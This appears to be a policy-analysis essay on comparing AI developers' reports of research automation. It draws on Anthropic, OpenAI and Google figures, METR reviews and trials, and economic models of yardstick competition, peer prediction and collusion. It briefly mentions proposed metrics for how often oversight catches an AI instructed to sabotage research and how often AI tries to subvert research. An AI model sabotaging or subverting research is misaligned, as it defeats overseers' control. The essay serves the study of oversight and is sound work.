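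Google reports that AI generates 50% of its new code. Chan and colleagues take this figure from the earnings call that Google's parent company, Alphabet, held for the last quarter of 2025. The figure covers all of Google, including many programmers whose work has nothing to do with training AI models.

Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published comparable figures. A regulator that wanted to judge Anthropic against the other developers' average would currently have one detailed report and one statistic about code to compare it with.

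### Putting the figures on one scale

The reported numbers include percentages, ratios and levels of autonomy. One way to compare them is to convert each into AI's share of some total. If agents work 3.1 hours for every human hour, they account for 3.1 of every 4.1 hours, or 76%. Anthropic's ratio of six to one becomes 86%.

| Developer | What the share measures | Period | Who or what measured it | AI's share |
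|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research and development that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | Anthropic's models | 26% |
| Anthropic | Research and development in which Claude at least "collaborates" | August 2026 | Anthropic's models | over 90% |
| Anthropic | Merged code that Claude wrote | May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% |
| Anthropic | Hours worked by employee-directed agents, out of agent and employee hours | August 2026 | Anthropic | 86% |
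| OpenAI | Hours worked by agents, out of agent and human hours | mid-August 2026 | OpenAI | 76% |
| Google | New code that AI generated | late 2025 or early 2026 | Google | 50% |

Anthropic's rank depends on which row is used to represent it. It looks far less automated than OpenAI or Google at 26% and more automated than both at over 90%, although both figures come from the same index in the same month.

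The two rows for hours are the closest match, but even they may not measure the same thing. If Anthropic's agents wait for 80% of the time and the six-to-one ratio includes the waiting, they actively work only 1.2 hours for each employee hour. Their share would then fall from 86% to 55%, below OpenAI's 76%, though OpenAI's share would fall too if its figure included waiting. The figures also cover different people. Anthropic's study includes staff such as lawyers and salespeople, while OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

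Two developers that have automated exactly the same work can report different figures if they weight tasks differently. Suppose AI leads 60% of the coding and nothing else at both companies. If coding makes up 50% of one company's index and 30% of the other's, the first would report 30% and the second 18%.

Because Anthropic's 26% depends on a cut-off between levels, a task that moves from just below "leads" to just above it adds as much to the figure as one that moves up from no AI involvement. Two careful raters who disagree slightly about where level 4 begins could therefore report very different shares. Anthropic's share also rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so a difference between one developer's February figure and another's August figure would mostly reflect when they were measured.

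Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on work by Epoch AI, which divided AI research into six categories with more than sixty tasks and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic used the rating scale to produce its 26%, while OpenAI used the categories to sort the text its coding agents generate, so the two companies have no figure in common. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that text. This doesn't establish how much planning AI does, because a one-line decision may determine a month of work.

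### One developer, several answers

The figures for speed at Anthropic are even further apart than those for automation. The increase is 52 times on the training-code test, 8 times for code per engineer and 1.9 times for progress on its capability index. In the informal polls and interviews that METR drew on, employees with access to the strongest internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is roughly double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

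These results may be compatible. The employees compared their work with a world without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress before October 2025, when its researchers were already using AI. Bottlenecks in the rest of the research would also widen the gap. But the figures give different impressions of the company, so a regulator would have to specify which one it wanted.

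Some figures can support opposite conclusions about autonomy. If agents take on harder tasks and need help more often, both their hours and the share of tasks that need human intervention will rise. The rise in hours will suggest more autonomy, and the rise in interventions will suggest less. In a similar pattern at Anthropic, the share of AI sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, while agent hours were growing.

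### Why METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate

How a developer collects its evidence can also distort a comparison. For example, in its February risk report, which METR reviewed in May 2026, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, and that the risk of catastrophe was therefore very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several faults in the survey besides the miscounted answer. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have chosen it even if they each put the chance at 40%.

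Five employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It warned that employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. The questionnaire's wording could also have influenced them. Staff read in its opening line that it was a main input for ruling a safety level in or out, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

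METR also objected to the argument itself. Even if AI couldn't replace every researcher, the risk might not be low, because research could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR wasn't completely independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

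A regulator that compared survey results without examining the questions could penalise the more careful developer. If a rival let its staff answer with any percentage and their answers averaged 30%, it would have to report a 30% chance that AI could replace a researcher, while Anthropic could report that nobody thought it likely.

### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics for tracking automated research and its effects. They recommend using several together, since no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

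Five of the metrics come from experiments, which measure how well AI performs research tasks, how it compares with people and with human-AI teams, how often a company's oversight catches an AI instructed to sabotage research, how prone models are to misbehave, and how much the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Two rely on surveys, one about productivity and the other about AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three come from daily operations and track how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work contains defects, and how often AI tries to subvert the research. The other four cover how many researchers the organisation has and how well they perform, how it divides its computing power, what share of its research spending goes to computing, and which actions AI may take with or without human approval.

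Computing's share of research spending is one of the easiest to standardise. Chan and colleagues define it as

(computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100.

As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Companies already track both costs for budgets and taxes, and Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of research could make the figures comparable across companies.

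A hypothetical developer that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a computing share of 75%. If it classifies a $2 billion training run as production rather than research, its share drops to 67%, so the tax definition would need to specify how to classify such runs. Even with a common definition, the metric wouldn't reliably measure automation. If the price of computing doubles, the original share rises from 75% to 86% without AI doing any more of the work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that larger training runs, price changes and waste can all raise the share.

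Some other metrics could be partly standardised. Developers could measure how much less computing power they need to reach the same score on the same test, although this wouldn't distinguish improvements found by AI from those found by people. Lists of what AI may do without approval could use common categories, such as changing production code or starting a training run. But a written rule may differ from practice, for instance if people approve requests without reading them.

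Defects in AI's work would be harder to compare. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and "human review" may mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. Figures for how a company divides its computing power are also hard to compare, because developers organise their research differently and may put the same activity in different categories.

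Chan and colleagues warn that without standard measurement protocols, comparing or combining the companies' figures could be misleading. They are particularly concerned about figures that involve subjective judgement, such as productivity surveys. They also expect the figures to be hard to verify, because the companies would collect most of them internally. Outside organisations could corroborate the results, or run the same survey at every company.

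Standardisation would leave two other limitations. Many of the metrics record automation only after it has happened, when there may be less time to respond. And if AI has automated all of the research except one task that slows it down, the metrics may barely change when AI masters that task, even though progress suddenly speeds up.

### What would a common definition have to fix?

A common definition of research automation would need a boundary around research, a list of tasks and a weight for each. Epoch AI's list is an obvious starting point, although Epoch describes it as a first attempt and has asked for corrections. The definition should fix the weights in advance instead of letting each developer recalculate them from current timesheets, because the hours people spend on a task fall as AI takes it over. Suppose researchers spend 50 hours on coding and 50 on other work, and AI then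 leads all the coding, so people spend only 5 hours supervising it. AI leads 50% of the work if the weights are the original hours, but only 9% (5 hours out of 55) if they are the new hours.

Research acceleration has to be measured against a fixed baseline. Suppose a developer's models gained 10 points a year on some index until 2024, 15 points a year in 2024 and 2025, and 24 points a year since. Its current progress is 2.4 times the first rate but only 1.6 times the second, so whether it has passed 2x depends on the baseline. Anthropic has changed its baseline. An earlier version of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, while the July 2026 version refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A definition of research acceleration would also have to specify the index and whether developers should report the total speedup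 or only the part due to AI.

In each report, developers should identify the period and models covered, including models in internal use, and separate observations from forecasts. Under this rule, Anthropic could have reported in November that it expected to exceed 2x but had not established this for Mythos 5.2, and a regulator could have compared each statement with OpenAI's matching statement.

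The raters need a common standard as well. A regulator could give every developer the same sample of work records, with confidential details removed, and ask it to have its model rate them. If one developer's model rated 40% of the sample as work that AI "leads" and another's rated 20%, much of the difference between their reports might come from the raters. The regulator could repeat the exercise whenever a developer replaced its rating model.

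Any list of tasks will go out of date, because research changes and AI creates new work, such as reviewing what agents have done. When the regulator revises the list, it could require developers to report under both the old and new versions for one reporting period, so that readers can tell whether a change in the figures comes from the new list or from the research itself.

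## What can rivals' reports reveal when all developers face the same shocks?

Common definitions would make automation reports comparable, but a comparison can still be uninformative. When two developers report honestly and use the same tasks, weights and baseline, one developer's report helps to explain the other's speedup if the speedup came from a new chip that both can buy, but not if it came from a technique nobody else knows.

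In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström worked out when such comparisons are worth making. An employer who can't observe effort sees only output, which also depends on luck. Other workers' output is useful if it shows how much of that luck was shared. In the 1981 version of the paper, Holmström concluded that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing workers is useful only for the information it provides.

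The Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) gives the general rule, which economists call the informativeness principle. An extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what a person did, beyond what the existing signal shows. The lecture's example is burglary insurance. A break-in is evidence that the customer took too few precautions, so the customer should pay something when one happens. But if precautions don't affect how much damage a burglar does once inside, the size of the loss adds no evidence, and the insurer should cover the rest.

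By this rule, a regulator should consult a rival's report only if it helps to interpret the developer's own. The rival's report can help by showing how much of the developer's figure comes from conditions that affect all developers.

### What cancels and what remains

A developer's reported acceleration can be divided into four parts. For developer *i*, the reported figure is

*r*ᵢ = *g* + *d*ᵢ + *m* + *e*ᵢ.

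Here *g* is the common pace, the true acceleration that all developers share, *d*ᵢ is how far developer *i*'s true acceleration lies above or below *g*, and *m* is the shared measurement error. The term *e*ᵢ is any error or distortion in developer *i*'s own report, whether from a badly worded survey or a deliberate lie.

When the regulator subtracts the others' average, *g* and *m* disappear, because they are the same in every report. The gap that remains is

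(*d*ᵢ − others' average *d*) + (*e*ᵢ − others' average *e*).

A regulator that compares developers doesn't need to know how much a power shortage slowed one developer's research, because the shortage slowed its rivals too. In *Prizes and incentives*, Nalebuff and Stiglitz likewise valued comparison because it adjusts rewards automatically when conditions change for everyone.

Comparing the reports removes the pace common to all developers, which may be what the public most needs to know. Reading the reports individually doesn't reveal it either, because they contain a shared error. The regulator therefore needs a measure of acceleration that doesn't come from the developers' reports.

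Filtering common shocks out of an evaluation can also remove the reason to respond to them. Holmström advises against fully filtering oil prices out of oil executives' pay, because executives should consider the price when they invest. Similarly, developers should strengthen their oversight if a new tool speeds up research at every developer, but a regulator that looked only at gaps between their reports would give them no reason to do so.

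Comparing developers' reports fully cancels a shared shock only if the shock affects every report by the same amount. A chip shortage might reduce acceleration by 0.3x at four developers and by 0.1x at a fifth that makes its own chips. The fifth developer's reported acceleration would then rise by 0.2x relative to the others' average, even though it had changed nothing and reported accurately.

Errors may also multiply figures instead of adding to them. If every developer overstates its acceleration by 50%, true figures of 1.6x and 2.4x become 2.4x and 3.6x. The gap grows from 0.8x to 1.2x, but the higher figure is still 1.5 times the lower one. A regulator that suspects this kind of error should compare ratios rather than differences.

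### Five developers

Suppose that five developers have true accelerations of 1.5x, 1.6x, 1.7x, 1.6x and 2.4x. The table shows the gap between each developer's report and the average of the other four reports under three kinds of reporting.

| Developer | True acceleration | Gap if all are honest | Gap if only E lies, reporting 1.6x | Gap if all subtract 0.3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5x | −0.325x | −0.125x | −0.325x |
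| B | 1.6x | −0.2x | 0 | −0.2x |
| C | 1.7x | −0.075x | +0.125x | −0.075x |
| D | 1.6x | −0.2x | 0 | −0.2x |
| E | 2.4x | +0.8x | 0 | +0.8x |

When all five developers report honestly, E stands out clearly, but its figure also distorts the yardsticks used to judge the others. B, for example, appears 0.2x slower than its rivals, although three of the four are within 0.1x of it.

If E reports 1.6x, its figure is exactly average, and C, which has told the truth, now has the highest figure. E can hide this way with only a rough idea of what its rivals will report. If all five developers subtract 0.3x, the gaps between their reports stay the same, so the regulator still notices E. However, the average report falls from 1.76x to 1.46x, and the regulator can't detect this by comparing the reports.

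The same five reports could also arise if all five developers were really at 2.4x and A, B, C and D understated their figures while E was honest. The regulator would receive 1.5x, 1.6x, 1.7x, 1.6x and 2.4x, as it did when everyone was honest. If it audited only the outlier, it would audit E, the one developer that told the truth.

An unusual report is a reason to look more closely, and what the regulator finds will depend on what other evidence it can get. For example, after surveying 349 technical workers, METR reviewed the seven who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work on two or more questions. METR could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that they had exaggerated. It was somewhat suspicious of two more. A fifth seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as greater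 speed or quantity than greater value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

### How far rivals narrow the range

How much a regulator can learn about one developer from the others depends on the correlation, ρ, between their figures. The correlation is 0 if the figures are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose there are *n* honest developers whose figures vary equally, and every pair has the same correlation. After the regulator has seen the other developers' figures, the fraction of the variance in one developer's figure that remains unexplained is

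1 − ρ²(*n* − 1) / (1 + (*n* − 2)ρ).

The part after the minus sign is the share of the variance that the others' average explains. If each figure has a variance of 1, the others' average has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 2)ρ)/(*n* − 1) and a covariance of ρ with the developer's own figure. By a standard statistical result, the explained share is the square of that covariance divided by the average's variance. Nobody has measured ρ for AI developers, so the correlations in the next table are illustrative.

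| Correlation | Two developers | Five developers | Unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Suppose that before reading any reports, a regulator expects a developer's figure to be about 1.7x, with a standard deviation of 0.4x, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.9x to 2.5x. If the correlation between developers' figures is 0.8, honest reports from four rivals reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2x and halve the width of the range. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation falls only to 0.36x, and the range narrows by only about 10%.

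Weak correlation is a more serious problem than the small number of developers. At a correlation of 0.8, five developers provide almost as much information as an unlimited number would, but at 0.3, even an unlimited number would leave 70% of the variance unexplained.

When the correlation is weak, subtracting the others' full average can add noise. Under the same assumptions, full subtraction reduces the variance only if ρ is greater than 1/*n*. With two developers and a correlation of 0.3, the difference between their figures has a variance 40% higher than that of either figure. The regulator would do better to subtract only part of the rival's deviation from its expected value.

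If the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large at every developer, the regulator can learn as much from the average as from the individual figures. Holmström made this point about the average as a measure of workers' effort. The industry-wide aggregates that Chan and colleagues suggest would then be enough for a comparison. But if one developer lies or makes an unusually large error, the regulator will want the separate figures, because an average can't show which developer is responsible.

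Estimating the correlation would take time. Quarterly reports would provide only eight figures per developer in two years, and two series that both rise will look correlated even if they rise for unrelated reasons. The regulator could compare quarterly changes instead, but it would have only seven per developer.

Even a well-estimated correlation between developers' reports can't separate common shocks from shared errors. Averaging reports from more developers reduces their separate errors but not an error they all share. If each developer's own error has a standard deviation of 0.3x, averaging five reports reduces it to 0.13x. A shared error with the same standard deviation stays at 0.3x, however many reports are averaged.

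The formula also assumes that the reports are honest, but people who know how their figures will be used may adjust them. Holmström saw this in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where he collected data from factories for a model that would advise managers on investment. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get them the resources they needed. After some months he recommended abandoning the project, partly because he doubted the data.

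### What could move every developer at once?

Computing power is the most obvious source of common shocks. Chan and colleagues note that a shortage could limit how much AI accelerates research. If the shortage slowed research by the same proportion with and without AI, research acceleration wouldn't change. It would fall only if the shortage hampered AI agents more than human researchers, for instance because there were too few chips to run the agents. But a developer that compared its speed with its own earlier speed, as METR did for Anthropic, would report a fall in both cases.

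Published research can also speed up every developer. If an academic group publishes a better way to train AI agents, each developer can adopt it within months, and *g* rises. If one developer discovers the method and keeps it secret, only its own *d* rises, and rivals' reports become less useful as evidence about that developer. Anthropic has already cited commercial sensitivity as a reason for withholding details of how it accelerates its research.

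An improvement to an AI programming tool will probably help its maker first, so shared tools are a weaker source of common shocks than their wide use suggests. Half the respondents to METR's survey regularly used Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, so an improvement to it would affect many programmers at once. But most of them worked outside the leading AI developers. Chan and colleagues list Codex, Antigravity and Claude Code as products of the leading companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have reason to use their own.

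Developers may therefore have less in common than water companies do, particularly if their advantages come from their own secret methods and tools. They may still share many measurement errors, because they ask their employees similar questions and use similar tests.

### An error that programmers and experts shared

A 2025 trial shows how people can agree about AI's effect on their work and still be wrong. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and were not employees of AI developers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then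 determined whether they could use AI for each task.

The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI. This means they worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI, although their estimate after the trial implied 1.25 times.

Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and machine-learning experts predicted 38% less. An observer comparing the two forecasts would have seen almost perfect agreement, but both were wrong by more than 55 percentage points.

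The slowdown finding is now dated. The programmers mostly used AI models from early 2025, and the researchers warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI reduced task times by 18% for the original programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than a year earlier, but considered the data very weak evidence of how much.

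This time, the trial probably understated how useful AI was. Some programmers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people further.

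Trials like METR's could therefore make every AI developer's report too low, just as staff surveys could make them all too high. If one developer used a survey and another used a trial, the difference in method could make their reports differ even if AI had sped up their research equally. For example, if AI made research 1.8 times as fast at both, the survey might give 2.2x and the trial 1.5x.

Some shared errors don't affect everyone equally. In METR's 2026 survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR tentatively explains this by saying that they knew about its earlier findings and had lowered their estimates, though it also considered that they might have overcorrected or might do different work. If knowing about overestimation does lower people's estimates, a developer that warned its employees about it would report a lower figure than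 its rivals and appear to have automated less.

METR would like to repeat its survey inside major AI companies to compare their answers using a consistent method. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about the value of employees' work than the employees are. If every developer were asked the same questions, many of the errors that now differ between developers would be the same for all of them. Comparisons between developers would then be more reliable, but all the figures could still be too high.

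### Can a regulator pay for the truth?

If developers' true accelerations are correlated, a regulator can in theory use one developer's report to induce another to report honestly. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean established the general result in the 1980s. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche explain that it works because firms in different situations have different expectations about their rivals. A regulator can therefore offer a firm a bet on its rivals' reports that is fair if the firm is honest but unfavourable if it lies.

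The bonus and penalty that Armstrong and Sappington describe for two firms are a bet of this kind. To see how the amounts depend on correlation, suppose a developer's acceleration is either high or low, and a developer with high acceleration would gain *G* by reporting that it is low. Let *q* be the probability that two developers' true accelerations match, and assume that the rival reports honestly. The regulator pays a developer that reports low acceleration a bonus of

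*G*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)

if its rival also reports low acceleration, and charges it a penalty of

*Gq* / (2*q* − 1)

if the rival reports high acceleration. An honest developer breaks even on average, and a liar loses exactly *G*. As *q* approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the stakes become enormous. With a gain of 6 and a match 51% of the time, the bonus is 147 and the penalty 153.

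In theory, even a very weak correlation is enough. Armstrong and Sappington doubted that very large penalties would be practical, but Faure-Grimaud and Reiche are less worried about this for regulated companies, which tend to be large and have many shareholders with diversified investments. They point out that California was asking federal regulators to impose a $9 billion charge on electricity companies.

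The largest AI developers might be able to afford such a penalty too, but a government would find it hard to defend. If developers' accelerations match 55% of the time, an honest developer with low acceleration has a 45% chance of paying a penalty 5.5 times as large as the gain from lying. It would owe the money because its rival's acceleration was different, and a court might reasonably object.

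Peer prediction is a related method for situations where nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) presents a version intended for product reviews and similar ratings. It rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report, not for matching it.

Their numerical example can be adapted to AI developers. Suppose AI is equally likely to be accelerating research across the industry a lot or only a little. Each developer has an 85% chance of measuring strong acceleration in the first case and a 45% chance in the second. A developer that measures weak acceleration should still think there is a 54% chance that its rival has measured strong acceleration. If the regulator paid developers for agreeing, this developer would do best to report strong acceleration as well.

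With peer prediction, the regulator uses the developer's report to forecast the rival's. It predicts a 54% chance that the rival will report strong acceleration if the developer reports weak acceleration, and a 71% chance if the developer reports strong acceleration. Once the rival has reported, the developer's score is the logarithm of the probability the regulator gave to that outcome. A developer that measured weak acceleration believes the 54% forecast is correct, so its expected score is −0.69 if it is honest and about −0.75 if it lies. Scores are negative because probabilities are less than 1, but the regulator can add a fixed payment without changing the incentive.

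The small difference between the two scores matters because Miller and colleagues assume that people gain nothing directly from what they report, whereas AI developers have a lot to gain or lose. To outweigh the benefit of lying, each point would have to be worth about 15 times that benefit, or about $1.5 billion if a developer could gain $100 million by lying. A developer that honestly reported strong acceleration would then earn about $1.35 billion less if its rival reported weak acceleration than if its rival also reported strong acceleration.

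The regulator and the developers must also agree on the probabilities in the example, but nobody knows them for AI research. Experts disagree even about how much AI can accelerate research. A developer could expect a better score from a false report if its beliefs differed enough from the regulator's.

Honesty is also a developer's best choice only if it expects its rivals to be honest. If all the others report strong acceleration whatever they find, it does best to do the same. Each developer then scores −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest, so the developers would all benefit from sending reports that contain no information.

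Finally, both methods can elicit only what developers believe. Miller and colleagues assume that people's errors are independent once the true quality of the product is taken into account. If developers share a measurement error, even an honest report is wrong, and a developer may even gain by copying a rival's flawed survey, because this helps it predict the rival's report. The programmers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down. A scheme that scored their reports against one another could have rewarded them for accurately reporting that mistaken belief.

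## How could a few developers coordinate their reports without an agreement?

Peer prediction fails when every developer expects its rivals to send the same report whatever they find. Developers could come to expect this without talking to each other, because each publishes figures, reads its rivals' figures and publishes again a few months later, knowing that its rivals read its figures too.

### Understating together and slowing down together

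Suppose five developers that used to report an acceleration of 1.8x all start to report 1.3x. They may have coordinated to underreport, while research runs as fast as before. Or they may have coordinated to give AI less of the research to do, in which case 1.3x is accurate.

*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) counts it as collusion whether firms agree not to reduce their costs or jointly manipulate what they report about their productivity. Customers of regulated monopolies lose in both cases. With AI research, a government worried about the pace might welcome a joint slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a legal speed limit. But no government benefits from wrongly believing that research has slowed.

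| What the developers do | True acceleration | Reported acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and report honestly | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| Carry on and all understate | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| All use less AI and report honestly | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| All use slightly less AI and also understate | 1.5x | 1.3x |

A regulator that receives five reports of 1.3x can't tell which of the last three rows applies. It needs a measure of acceleration that doesn't come from the developers' reports. Even a real slowdown may disappoint the government if developers cut back only on automated safety research, but honest reports would at least let officials see that something had changed.

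### The price of breaking ranks

Without an agreement to enforce, developers will keep to a shared pattern of reporting only if each finds it worthwhile. Economists study this with a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice over and over. Suppose each firm earns *K* per round while all of them keep to the pattern. A firm that breaks the pattern earns a larger amount, *D*, once. The others then abandon the pattern for good, and every firm earns *N* per round, the payoff when each does what is best for itself in that round.

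How the firm weighs the one-time gain against the later loss depends on its discount factor, δ, which is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. Keeping to the pattern forever is worth *K*/(1 − δ), while breaking ranks is worth *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ). The firm keeps to the pattern if

δ ≥ (*D* − *K*) / (*D* − *N*).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. If it is low, even impatient firms can sustain the pattern.

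Suppose each developer's true figure is 1.8x but all of them report 1.3x, which keeps restrictions away and is worth 10 to each developer every quarter. A developer that alone reports 1.8x earns 25 that quarter, because officials trust its evidence and investors take notice. After that, all the developers report honestly, the restrictions arrive, and each earns 0. The critical discount factor is (25 − 10)/25, or 0.6, so a developer does better by continuing to report 1.3x if it values a payoff next quarter at more than 0.6 of the same payoff today. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that value is about 0.98, so the developers could easily keep underreporting.

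Chong and Huet (2006) point out in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* that the discount factor also reflects the chance of another round. If a developer thinks the reporting scheme has only a 50% chance of surviving another quarter, its effective discount factor falls to 0.49, and it stops coordinating with the others. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals within a year also has little reason to care about later rounds.

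### How the yardstick changes the temptation

Dijkstra and colleagues calculated the critical discount factor for four yardsticks. In their model, each firm is a local monopoly whose manager chooses its unit cost. The manager cares equally about the firm's profit and about a private benefit from not working hard to cut costs. With the numbers from their experiment, the private benefit per unit sold is *c* − *c*²/24 at a unit cost of *c*. It peaks at 6, when the cost is 12. If all firms choose 12, the regulated price is also 12, profit is zero, and every manager earns 6 per unit.

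When the regulator sets each firm's price at the others' average cost, a manager who stops coordinating and cuts the firm's cost to 0 still sells at 12 and earns 12 per unit. In later rounds every firm has a cost of 0 and every manager earns nothing. The critical discount factor is therefore (12 − 6)/(12 − 0), or 1/2.

A best-practice yardstick sets every firm's price at the lowest cost of any firm. A manager who cuts cost below 12 lowers the firm's own price by the same amount, so the firm makes no extra profit and the manager loses some of the private benefit. Since no manager gains by undercutting the others, the critical discount factor is 0. If a regulator judged every AI developer's oversight against the best performer, the best performer would likewise have no reason to improve, because any improvement would only raise the standard it had to meet.

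If the price is the average of all firms' costs, weighted by size, the critical discount factor is again 1/2 when the firms are equal in size. With two firms, one twice the size of the other, it rises to 1, and collusion fails however patient they are. Without collusion, the large firm's best choice is a cost of 8, because its own cost makes up two thirds of the price, and the small firm's best choice is 4. The price is then 6.67, and the small firm's manager earns 6 per unit from profit and private benefit together. This is the same as under collusion, so the manager loses nothing if collusion ends.

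### An experiment with a chat window

Dijkstra and colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory at the University of Groningen in 2013. The 132 students in the first part played in pairs, with one firm twice the size of the other. They played at least 20 rounds, and from round 20 onwards the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. In every round, the players could chat anonymously before choosing their costs, and then they learned everyone's costs and their own earnings. Under full collusion, both firms would choose a cost of 12.

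| Yardstick | Critical discount factor | Predicted price without collusion | Rounds with full collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 0 | 12 | 92.0% | 11.65 |
| All-firm average, unweighted | 1/2 | 6 | 71.2% | 10.99 |
| Others' average | 1/2 | 1 | 56.1% | 9.80 |
| All-firm average, weighted by size | 1 | 6.67 | 43.4% | 10.76 |

Collusion was generally more common where the critical discount factor was lower. The 92.0% is hard to interpret, though, because firms under a best-practice yardstick can arrive at 12 without colluding. None of them gains by moving away from it alone. The gap between 56.1% and 43.4% was not statistically significant. The result in the last row also went against the theory, which predicts no collusion at a critical discount factor of 1.

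Using the others' average as the yardstick produced the lowest prices, even though the firms colluded in more than half the rounds. In the rounds without collusion, prices averaged 7.12 under this yardstick, compared with 9.76 under the weighted average. A regulator choosing a yardstick therefore has to consider both how often firms will collude under it and how well it works when they don't.

In the second part, 423 students played in groups of two or three firms, some equal in size and some unequal, under either the others' average or the weighted all-firm average. Full collusion was equally common under both, at 52.8%. The average price was 9.71 under the others' average and 10.32 under the weighted all-firm average, but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak.

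Unequal size seems to have made collusion harder. Full collusion occurred in 68.3% of cases among equal firms and 42.7% among unequal ones under the others' average, and in 64.2% and 45.1% under the weighted average. The theory predicts this effect only for the weighted average, so payoffs alone don't explain the results. The experiment may understate how much inequality matters in practice, because the experimenters set the exchange rates so that every player in a group would earn the same amount of money from full collusion. This removed one likely cause of disagreement.

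Adding firms did not reliably reduce collusion in the laboratory. Going from two equal firms to three reduced full collusion from 73.8% to 62.8% under the others' average, but increased it from 56.2% to 71.7% under the weighted average. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017) found that adding equal-sized firms may also make collusion easier in theory under the weighted average, though the laboratory effect was stronger than the theory predicts. Nobody has run the experiment with five players who differ as much as AI developers do.

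The chat window limits what the experiment can show about tacit coordination. Players could propose that everyone choose 12, and no authority could fine them for it. Dijkstra and colleagues allowed communication partly because groups of more than two players find it hard to sustain collusion without it. The players also chose their firms' actual costs, which the regulator observed correctly, so they were coordinating on what their firms did and had no opportunity to lie.

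### An experiment without one

In an earlier experiment at Tilburg University, described in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) had pairs of students play as firms for 50 rounds, communicating only through their choices. In 16 pairs, each firm's price cap was the other firm's cost, which is the others' average when there are two firms. In the other 13 pairs, the cap was the average of both firms' costs. A cost of 4 was best for society, but a pair earned most if both firms chose 20.

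Costs started at about 13 in both groups and gradually rose. By round 40, pairs under the others' average had reached a mean cost of 18.4. These pairs colluded perfectly in an average of 27.3 of the 50 rounds, compared with 11.3 for pairs under the all-firm average. Only 19% of pairs under the others' average never colluded perfectly, compared with more than 60% under the all-firm average.

In theory, without collusion, judging each firm against the other firms' average would achieve 100% of the possible benefit to customers and firms, and judging it against the average of all firms would achieve 91%. In the experiment, the other firms' average achieved 76% and the all-firm average achieved 88%. Full collusion would have achieved 73%, only three points less than the yardstick that was better in theory.

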